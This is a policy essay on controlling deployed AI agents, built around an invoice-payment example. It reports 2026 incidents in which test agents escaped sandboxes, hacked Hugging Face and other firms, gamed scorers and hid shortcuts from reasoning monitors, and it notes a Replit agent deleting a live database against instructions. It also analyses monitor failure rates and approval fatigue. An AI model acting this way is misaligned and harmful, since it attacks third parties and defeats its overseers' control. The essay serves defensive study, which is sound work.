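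The operator can close some of those gaps with a trial in the real office under tight permissions, and the rule of three suggests how quickly it could loosen them. Suppose the invoice firm lets its agent pay only bills under $100, and a clerk checks the bank's records. After 300 payments without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 1%, so the expected loss is at most about $1 per payment. After 3,000, the bound on the failure rate falls to 0.1%, and the firm could raise the payment limit to $1,000 while keeping the same bound on expected loss.

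At 40 payments a day, the first stage takes about eight working days and the second about 75. Justifying a $10,000 limit in the same way would take 30,000 clean payments, or about three years. Strictly speaking, the firm would also have to start again whenever the developer replaced the model. A trial can therefore support modest permissions quite quickly, but a firm that wants to grant large ones soon will have to rely on something besides its payment record. A fraudster might also ignore the agent until the limit is high enough to be worthwhile.

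Sampling runs after release can find failures too rare for any trial to catch. Suppose an agent fails once in 23,500 runs and its customers run it a million times a month. It would fail about 43 times a month, but a firm using it to make 10,000 payments a year might not see a failure for more than two years. If reviewers checked a random 1% of all customers' runs, they would have a 35% chance of finding a failure in the first month and a better than 99% chance within a year.

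Software can do much of the reading. In its scan, Anthropic used a first check that took little compute to reduce 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Sampling also finds harm that the victims have missed. Anthropic's July report describes break-ins at three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed them.

Sampling runs requires access to them, however. A developer that hosts its model could sample across all its customers if their contracts allowed it, so it is best placed to find rare failures. Each operator sees only its own agent but can best judge whether a particular payment was wrong. For open-weight models, there may be nobody who holds the combined record. A sample that combined what developers and operators can see would predict more than either could alone.

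## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models under test had broken into real organisations' systems. People on every side of the debate now cite these cases. They are hard to use as evidence about released products because they happened during tests.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The trouble began during training in May, when agents that were supposed to work alone started leaving messages for one another inside OpenAI's research systems, and some reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team saw signs of both in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on call decided the test could continue.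 According to the OpenAI report, the managers who handled a related outage in July did not understand what the messages meant.

That test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some may have no solution. From July 8, agents stuck on the hard tasks began exchanging messages again and got past the controls meant to keep them offline. Between July 10 and 13, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into a few accounts on other companies' services. By July 19, they had got into OpenAI's research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

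Most of this activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributes roughly 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the agents, reported the attack to the police and disclosed it on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after a security alert on July 19, and said so publicly on July 21.

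METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that the agents had worked out how to generate the test's answers within hours. Most then joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked, in case it rejected answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had first thought the attack was meant to steal the answers. Its version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the break-in could not have raised the agents' scores. Some agents described the hacking as wrong in their written reasoning and refused to take part.

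### The Claude and Gemini tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and on July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs. A contractor, Irregular, had built the exercises, in which Claude had to break into a fictional company. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the exercises online, contrary to the instructions.

| Model | What it did to outsiders | What it did when the target looked real |
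| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took login credentials from a company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised the company as real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials taken from a security company | Considered that the internet might be real, concluded that it was simulated and continued |
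| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found all three on July 24. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a fourth, which had gone undetected for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates that incident to January and attributes it to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

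In May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during another of Irregular's exercises, at least once by guessing passwords. The fictional target shared its name with a real company, as in the Opus 4.7 case. Gemini stopped once it identified its targets as real companies, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that it took no information. Irregular said it had told the developers concerned in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

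Irregular told Sabin that the same security issues lay behind the Gemini incident and those involving other developers' models. The Claude and Gemini cases therefore show how several models behaved after much the same mistake, and are not seven independent failures.

### A test with the internet left on deliberately

On July 28, UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. It had been running a routine hacking test. In such tests, AISI gives agents open internet access and disables some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

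In one incident, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that the institute found no resulting harm.

### Released products

In all these break-ins, the testers had told the models to hack something, but nobody had told them to attack these victims.

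The clearest unprompted case with a released product came in July 2025, when an agent made by Replit, which sells AI programming tools, deleted a company's live database even though its user had told it not to change anything. The user discovered the loss and made it public.

In other cases, people misused released products. In November 2025 Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on organisations, and that Anthropic itself had identified and disrupted the campaign. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, describe the hackers as sponsored by the Chinese state. They note that Claude carried out most of the operations autonomously but under human direction, whereas the agents at Hugging Face chose their own target.

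In September 2026 Google described a similar case, apparently motivated by money. An attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then set up agents built on an AI coding chatbot. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours (SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026)).

The two kinds of case need different controls. Limiting the Replit agent's permissions would have protected the database, and the user would have wanted that limit. The spies wanted Claude to do what it did, so only someone else could stop them. Anthropic could because it hosted the model and could see how they were using it.

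### Failed containment

The simplest explanation of the testing incidents is that the test environments were not sealed. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once audited systems like those in nuclear plants, calls sandboxes "notoriously insecure" in Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). Nuclear plants often keep critical systems physically disconnected from the internet. OpenAI's test environment was connected to another internal service, so Khlaaf does not consider it truly sealed. McKerchar also saw the Hugging Face break-in as more about containment than about the attacker. Anthropic reached a similar first judgement of its own cases in July, calling them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment.

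This explanation fits Irregular's exercises well, since an environment that really was offline would have prevented all of those break-ins. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents still got out. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company always tries to patch such gaps but cannot patch everything "a creative AI can do". The explanation does not fit the British case at all, because the institute had connected the agents on purpose.

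Most useful agents are also connected to other systems on purpose. The invoice agent needs access to the mailbox and the bank, and a firm that cut off both would have to pay its bills by hand. Better sandboxes would make testing safer, but a firm that uses a released agent mostly needs limits on what the agent can do through its connections.

### Failed training

Containment also does not explain why the models attacked anyone once they could. OpenAI found part of the explanation in its training. During one run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software, broke into the original, copied it and received a high reward.

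Anthropic revised its view by the end of August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still described a failure of operational security, but added two faults in the models: motivated reasoning about whether the targets were real, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model badly, using 80 sets of tasks in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model attacked outside companies. According to eSecurity Planet, it could still look largely normal in broad safety tests. A developer who relies on release testing could therefore train a model badly and find little wrong with it.

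The experiment shows that bad training can cause this behaviour, but not that it caused these incidents. Anthropic suspects that bad training contributed but rejects the idea that it was the only cause. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks better infrastructure and safeguards will not be enough unless developers also fix training, which he says they do not know how to do.

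Some models stopped when they recognised a real target, which suggests that better training could help. But Gemini and Anthropic's research model had both already broken in by then, which weakens this evidence. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better in tests like the British one. XenoSpectrum reports that one explanation is better training and the other is that the models were aware of being tested. If they behaved better because of that awareness, the improvement might disappear in real use.

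### Missing live monitoring

OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and of most agents its staff used for programming, but it did not run those monitors on the tests that led to the break-in. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. So OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week late, and Anthropic learned of its incidents months late. Hugging Face was monitoring its own systems and detected the intrusion within days.

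Monitoring is the explanation most relevant to released agents because it can work without sealing an agent in or training it perfectly, but people must act on what the monitor finds. On June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had an alert about agents moving through its network and let the test run. An invoice firm could make the same mistake if a busy clerk dismissed a software warning about a strange payment.

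Safeguards on AI models can also hinder a victim's defence. Covino and colleagues note that restrictions on the leading commercial models hampered Hugging Face's response, since a model that refuses to help attackers may also refuse to analyse an attack. Hugging Face's team used open models to reconstruct the attack.

### The wrong checkpoint

Like METR, Toner (2026) argues that rules built around release dates miss internal use. Toner directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. She would start by regularly running the tests that companies now run before a release, perhaps every quarter, on the best model inside the company. Covino and colleagues likewise want the White House's voluntary framework to apply as soon as a company starts using a model internally.

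The Hugging Face case supports Toner's diagnosis, because OpenAI never planned to release the research model. It is unclear how far European law would apply to such a model. The European Commission says the AI Act's duties cover a model's whole life, from the start of training. But in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori says there is no clear consensus on how regulators' powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation.

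Her remedy is harder to defend from these cases, because the agents broke out during tests of dangerous abilities, a kind of test she wants companies to run more often. Quarterly tests would tell outsiders more about unreleased models, but each would also give a powerful model with reduced safeguards another task that could lead it to attack other systems. The tests would need good containment and live monitoring from the start.

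The four explanations are compatible, and the Hugging Face break-in required at least the first three failures together. Better isolation would have kept the agents offline, better training might have made them give up on impossible tasks, and someone ready to act on a monitor's alerts could have ended the test. An earlier checkpoint would have helped only if it had led to one of these improvements.

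### Safeguards that were switched off

The developers had deliberately left some safeguards off, as is standard in hacking tests. OpenAI (2026) ran its agents without the filters that stop its customers from using a model for high-risk hacking. Anthropic did much the same, and says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did.

OpenAI makes stronger claims about its own case. It says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and that its automatic reviewer of agents' actions would have flagged many of the dangerous steps. It also reports that the tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more, when it ran the hacking tasks with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses.

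If this is right, the incidents are good evidence for controls on action, though poor evidence that ordinary customers' agents are about to break into other companies. The filters, the monitor and the reviewer all operate while an agent is running, and they account for much of the difference between the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the product OpenAI sells. A government would learn little about whether these controls work by testing only the bare model, and testing only the finished product would not show what happens when someone leaves them off.

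OpenAI's claims should be discounted somewhat, though. The company made them after the event, about a monitor it was running in August, and during its investigation it had used hindsight to improve its monitoring for this behaviour. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the claims, and Greenblatt makes clear that the agreement for METR and Redwood's investigation excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. An alarm a day early would have helped only if staff had responded better than they did in June.

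Safeguards against hacking also cover only part of what agents do. They might stop the invoice agent from breaking into a supplier's computer, but they aren't designed to stop it from paying the wrong supplier. The Replit agent deleted the database even though it was a finished product, sold with whatever protections its maker had chosen.

### What the developers changed

OpenAI restricted access to the research model and paused some training, and in late August it was still delaying its largest planned training run. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, the people on call must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to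 stop it. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down the worst cases without waiting for a person.

Anthropic built a filter that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside partners, then resumed them under stricter rules. The partners must check before every test that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor each run live. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. A firm that handles invoices could adopt this last rule at no cost.

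Outsiders also gained more access. Anthropic signed an eight-week agreement with METR for an independent investigation, under which its employees may share confidential information. In October it gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). Google reported that its testing partner had changed its procedures.

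Both OpenAI and Anthropic also changed how they train models, for example by rewarding a model for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely. But the most immediate changes were controls on what the companies' own agents could do. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its internal security and had reassigned about 150 product engineers to the work. It later admitted that this effort had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners. A company can overlook part of its own operations even when it is trying hard, which is a reason for outsiders to check them too.

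### How often released agents cause harm

None of these cases shows how often released agents cause harm. The rates that can be calculated from Anthropic's review come from hacking tests with safeguards off, and there is no comparable count for released products. The Replit deletion shows that a released agent can do serious damage unprompted, but one case is not enough to estimate whether that happens once in 10,000 tasks or once in 100 million.

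The public record also depends heavily on who searched and who chose to disclose. Anthropic found the Claude incidents by searching for them after OpenAI's announcement, and its first search missed one. The OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening internally for a while. METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. A rise in reported incidents during the summer of 2026 could therefore reflect more capable agents, more searching or both.

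The lack of reports about released agents is not reassuring either, because the firms that run them have less expertise than Anthropic and may not keep full records or want to publish their mistakes.

Covino and colleagues want Congress to ask AI companies how many times in the past year an internal agent acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those incidents the companies disclosed. METR has asked the companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious. Both proposals mainly concern agents that the companies use internally. Calculating an incident rate for released agents would also require operators to report harm and developers to report how many tasks their customers' agents had carried out.

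## How controls on action work, and what they cost

OpenAI's claim about its monitor concerns one control and one kind of harm. A firm with an invoice agent would use several controls together because each fails in a different way. Suppose the agent has matched the paper supplier's $4,200 bill to its purchase order and requests the payment. The firm lets the agent pay up to $2,000 without asking anyone.

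### One payment, control by control

The payment service must first identify the program making the request. In the system Oswal and Cadeddu built, the computing platform checks facts that the running program cannot set, such as where it runs, and issues a credential that expires within minutes. This makes it hard for another program to impersonate the invoice agent and keeps the agent's payments separate from the clerk's in the records. It does not prevent the real agent from requesting the wrong payment.

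The next control is least privilege. The agent has no permission to edit the suppliers' bank details, so a forged email cannot lead it to change them, but it still has permission to pay a forged bill. Permissions also tend to grow. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes financial firms that gradually relaxed their confirmation requirements, until a cautious pilot had the authority of a high-risk system without anyone having decided that it should.

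A separate program then compares the request with the firm's rules before any money moves. The rules might require that the payee is on the approved list, that the amount matches the order, and that nobody has already paid the invoice. An email that misleads the model does not change these rules, because they are outside the model. Joshi and colleagues cite advice from American and allied security agencies to run such a check on every call to a tool, not just when the agent starts. Their prototype refuses any action that no rule permits, and it can attach a duty to a permission. For example, the firm could allow payments to a new account on condition that the agent notifies the finance director, and have the system alert a person if the notice is late. But a rule can only use facts that the firm has recorded correctly, so if the firm has mistakenly approved a fraudulent supplier, the payment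 goes through.

Payments above $2,000 also need the clerk's approval, so this one, at $4,200, does too. The clerk may remember that this supplier has used the same bank for ten years, or can phone to ask about a change. This check catches errors in these larger payments that no rule describes, but only if the clerk reads the request.

The bank then counts the payment towards a daily limit of, say, $20,000 and 40 payments. This limit would not stop a single wrong payment of $4,200. It caps the loss when the other controls fail for any reason, but the agent could still lose $20,000 a day until someone noticed.

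A live monitor, often a second AI model, checks the agent's steps as the agent works. It may detect a problem that nobody wrote a rule for, such as six bills in a week from a supplier who usually sends one a month. But it is the least predictable of the controls, and will miss some bad payments and flag some good ones.

The log records the request, the rules in force, the decision and the clerk's approval. It prevents nothing by itself, but it helps the firm settle a later dispute with the supplier if the supplier can trust it. Oswal and Cadeddu link each entry mathematically to the entries before it, and customers can verify the log with a tool that runs outside the vendor's systems. These tools need checking too, since Oswal and Cadeddu admit that one of their verifiers checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready.

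If the bank holds the payment for a day, the firm has that long to find the mistake and cancel the payment. The firm can also shut the agent down. Oswal and Cadeddu's system checks the off switch at every request, so the agent's next action fails even if its credential has not expired. Shutting the agent down does not recover money already sent, and somebody then has to pay the remaining bills by hand.

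### Before the action or after it

A check before an agent acts can prevent harm, while a review of the logs afterward can only detect it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) therefore treats log review as a fallback. It is the only option for a firm that rents an agent from a company that supplies logs but no way to intercept the agent's actions. A live monitor can prevent harm if an action, such as a payment, is held until the monitor has checked it. Otherwise, it can only detect harm.

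Review has some advantages, though. The reviewer knows how things turned out, can compare hundreds of payments, and does not delay anyone. Review also helps a firm write better rules. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running each new rule without enforcing it at first, so the firm can see from the log how many legitimate payments the rule would have blocked.

### Rules about sequences

Kaptein and colleagues' paper is subtitled "Policies on Paths", where a path is the series of steps an agent has taken so far. Some harms come from a combination of steps that are each harmless alone. The invoice agent may need to open the file of suppliers' bank details and to email a supplier. If it sends the email after opening the file, it could give one supplier the other suppliers' account numbers. Ordinary permissions can forbid opening the file or sending email, but either ban would stop the agent from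 doing its job. A rule about the sequence could instead hold all outgoing email for approval once the agent has opened the file.

In the formal version, a rule takes four inputs: the agent's identity, its path, the step it proposes, and a record shared by all the firm's agents. It returns the probability that the step would break the rule. Ordinary permissions use only the agent's identity and the type of step. An instruction in the agent's prompt does not count as a rule, because it makes a bad step less likely without preventing it.

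The shared record matters when a firm has several agents. One agent might update supplier details while another pays bills. If the first enters a new account number and the second pays into it an hour later, neither agent's path looks odd on its own. With a shared record, the firm can hold payments for three days after any change of account.

These checks need not be slow, because a program can keep a short running summary of the path, such as whether a person has given approval and how sensitive the opened data was, instead of rereading thousands of steps.

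However, having too many rules can block ordinary actions. Kaptein and colleagues calculate the probability that a step breaks at least one rule as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, where each p is the probability that the step breaks a particular rule. If ten rules each give an ordinary payment a 5% probability of a violation, the combined probability is about 40%. A firm that blocks everything above 30% would then block that payment.

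The argument for sequence rules is logically sound, but the paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how much harm such rules prevent. Kaptein and Khan work at Kyvvu, which is developing a product of this kind. They acknowledge that its scores currently measure how serious a concern is and are not tested probabilities. A sequence rule also covers only the combinations someone anticipated, which is one reason to add a monitor.

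### False alarms

Suppose 40 out of a million actions are harmful. A monitor that catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will catch about 40 (0.99 × 40 = 39.6) and raise about 10,000 false alarms (0.01 × 999,960). Although the monitor is accurate, only about one alarm in 250 is real, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 25,000 to one.

At three minutes per alarm, checking them all would take a person about 500 hours. A reviewer who checked 160 alarms in each eight-hour day would find no real ones on more than half of days, and would be right 99.6% of the time if they dismissed every alarm without reading it.

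Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a real monitor that checks the actions of the company's programming agent before they take effect. A fast filter, tuned to err towards blocking, examines each action, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions, and misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. The table applies those rates to the same million actions.

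| Monitor | Harmful actions caught, of 40 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 40 | 10,000 | 1 in 250 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 40 | 100 | 1 in 3.5 |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone (93.4%, 8.5%) | 37 | 85,000 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Anthropic's two stages together (83%, 0.4%) | 33 | 4,000 | 1 in 120 |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but adds four missed harms. With only 52 cases, the true share of misses could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. The invoice agent's monitor could make the same mistake if the firm told the agent to "settle the overdue accounts" and the agent paid a bill the firm was disputing.

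Anthropic also keeps most alarms away from people. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. The system calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm then usually leads to one extra attempt instead of taking three minutes of somebody's time. This works better for programming, where there are often several ways to do a job, than for payments. If the monitor blocks the $4,200 payment, the clerk will probably have to look at it.

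### Approval fatigue

People who see a long run of harmless requests start approving them without reading, which researchers call approval fatigue. The largest measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers use the programming agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

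Anthropic used this study to justify a change to its own product, and the testers worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own at stake. People guarding their firm's bank account would probably do better than 13.6%. Low stakes are a less convincing explanation for the decline during a session, because they did not change. The testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

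Ordinary users of the product approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't checking them. But a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the prompts switched off. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, however, perhaps because they read plans more carefully or because plans need correcting more often.

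Smaller studies also find that people approve too much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40% to 67% of the overreaching actions that appeared in prompts, depending on the set-up. In the first randomised sample of 94 people, rules that participants wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval did. A firm should therefore test its payment rules on old invoices before relying on them.

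*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make a system less safe. By Anthropic's figures, a fresh reviewer stops 17% of the harmful actions they see, but one who has already seen 50 prompts stops about 5%. If a filter sent on only a few suspicious actions, including half of the harmful ones, a fresh reviewer would stop 8.5% of all harmful actions. Reviewers also disagree about what counts as risky; in the same paper, people who labelled 125 agent actions agreed only moderately.

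According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity told the US government that approval fatigue is a core weakness, and Microsoft argued for having people review only actions that are uncertain or have a large impact.

Better prompts would also help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31, the prompt had shown a command without making its effect clear. A clerk who sees only "Approve payment 88213?" has little information on which to base a decision. A better prompt would give the supplier, the amount, the date the account was last changed and, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends, whether anyone can undo the action.

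A firm can also test its reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether people catch them, rotating people between tasks, and keeping approval away from anyone who benefits from it. If the invoice firm added one fake bill to every 50 requests, the clerk would have a reason to keep reading, and the firm would learn how often the clerk catches one. The firm would need to have the bank block the fake bills in case the clerk approved them.

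### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

A monitor can examine an agent's actions, its written reasoning (the text a model produces while it works out what to do), or both. The reasoning sometimes contains the only evidence of a problem. For example, a payment to a changed account looks the same whether the agent verified the change or noticed a warning sign and ignored it. OpenAI's new rules for its internal agents depend on this kind of monitoring.

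Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how training can damage that evidence. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty was probably the cause.

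For every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, the model mentioned about 89. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, those 100 became 126 by the end, and the model mentioned about 80 of them. A count of mentions would then have fallen by about 10% while the number of shortcuts rose by 26%.

Reading the reasoning was still useful at the end of that run, since the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. But reasoning that mentioned no shortcut had become weaker evidence that nothing was wrong, and the invoice firm cannot tell whether its model's developer made the same mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic has also applied a similar penalty by accident. It affected about 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview,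 according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, and was at least the company's second such incident.

Avoiding the mistake may not be enough to keep reasoning readable. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports OpenAI research on two warning signs. Better initial training improves a model's ability to solve problems without writing its reasoning down, and later training by reward can increase its control over what it writes. Both are imperfect measures, but OpenAI's researchers expect more intelligent models to become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. UK AISI has tracked similar properties in its tests of frontier models, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are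 weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

Anthropic's monitor for its programming agent receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to the wrong decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of the agent's tools, the monitor did worse on the overreach cases. The monitor can block a harmful action even if the agent's reasoning looks innocent, but it would miss a bad intention behind an ordinary-looking payment. A firm that can afford both this kind of monitor and one that reads the agent's reasoning has good reason to run them separately.

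### Delay, privacy and lost usefulness

Automatic rule checks cause little delay. Joshi and colleagues' prototype took under 10 milliseconds per check, which adds less than a minute to a task of 5,000 steps. Human approval takes far longer. If the agent requests the $4,200 payment at 6 p.m., it may wait until the clerk arrives the next morning.

Outages are a bigger problem. If the program that checks the rules stops working, the firm must either let the agent act unchecked or stop it. Oswal and Cadeddu prefer stopping it, as do Kaptein and colleagues, so a failure in the checker halts every agent that depends on it. A checker that worked 99.9% of the time would still halt them for nearly nine hours a year. That hardly matters for an agent handling invoices due in 30 days, but it could matter a lot for one that keeps a hospital's records up to date.

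Setting up the controls takes work too. Oswal and Cadeddu found that an agent under their system needed several times as much code as the same agent without it. Most of that code can be reused, so the tenth agent takes much less work than the first, but a small firm with only one agent doesn't benefit from the reuse.

A log detailed enough to settle a dispute also contains the bank details and emails that the firm wants to keep private. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping the record of decisions widely available for audit while restricting access to the underlying content. Joshi and colleagues' log stores the names of data fields but not their values. This protects suppliers better, but an investigator could see only that the agent had sent an account number, not which one. If an outside company runs the monitor, it may also see the firm's emails.

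Controls also stop some useful work. Kaptein and colleagues aim to get the most value from completed tasks while keeping expected violations below a fixed limit, since a firm could avoid all violations by blocking every action but would then get nothing done. At Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a firm making 10,000 payments a year would have about 40 legitimate payments blocked, which a clerk could sort out in a few hours. Replacing one control with another can make an agent more useful. Anthropic reports that business users of its automated check complete about 25% more code changes, though the teams that adopted it may have differed in other ways from those that didn't.

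### Agents beyond a provider's reach

A provider's controls do not cover a criminal who runs a downloaded open-weight model. An honest firm can install its own controls around such a model, and might choose one to keep its invoices on its own computers.

Even an honest firm's controls may miss some of its agents. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that identity checks, rules and logs all depend on the agent contacting the system, so an agent that an employee set up privately can escape all of them. They have written software to search for such agents, but it is not yet in use.

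The bank's controls cover more agents because the bank can apply its daily limit to any program that requests a payment from the firm's account, whichever model the program uses and wherever it runs. But the controls apply only to payments, so an agent on a private computer can write fraudulent invoices without contacting the bank.

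## Comparisons with aircraft, medicines, nuclear plants, cars and automated trading

The bank's daily limit resembles a rule in American securities law that requires stockbrokers to check every order before it reaches the market. People on all sides of the debate about agents draw comparisons with industries like this one. Russell would have governments certify AI as they certify aircraft, and others have called for an "FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration. These industries control different things at different times, and each comparison with agents holds only in part.

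### Aircraft

Before an American airline can fly a new model of aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design, and each aircraft built to that design needs its own certificate. Stix and colleagues point out that a company also needs an experimental certificate before it test-flies a new aircraft, which can be long before it sells one. By contrast, Booth wrote in July that no laws governed the security of models running inside AI companies.

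A certified aircraft still needs a licensed pilot, and air traffic controllers keep it away from other aircraft. If a fault shows up in service, the FAA can order every owner to inspect or repair the part before flying again.

The Boeing 737 MAX needed controls during use as well as certification beforehand. The FAA certified it in 2017, and within about two years two of the planes had crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software had pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. Regulators around the world grounded the model, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, so *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which calls for outside evaluation of AI, is too generous when it presents aviation as an industry that rejects manufacturers' own assurances. The paper's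 example therefore includes a case where certification failed and grounding the aircraft limited the damage.

Aviation also learns from near misses. European law requires people in the industry to report dangerous occurrences, and companies and authorities share the reports. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) suggests this system as a possible model for AI. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026), an AI auditor, describes a case where no such system existed. A university had hired August to examine an agent that answered general questions, such as those about the academic calendar. The agent had started opening students' personal records, which it did not need. It did nothing further with them, and the engineers fixed the fault. But they made no official record because no internal rule required one, so there was no report to share with other universities that had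 similar agents.

A reporting duty is probably the easiest part of aviation to copy, because it doesn't depend on how an aircraft works. The main difference is that a pilot usually notices a near miss, while the university's engineers had to find theirs in the access logs.

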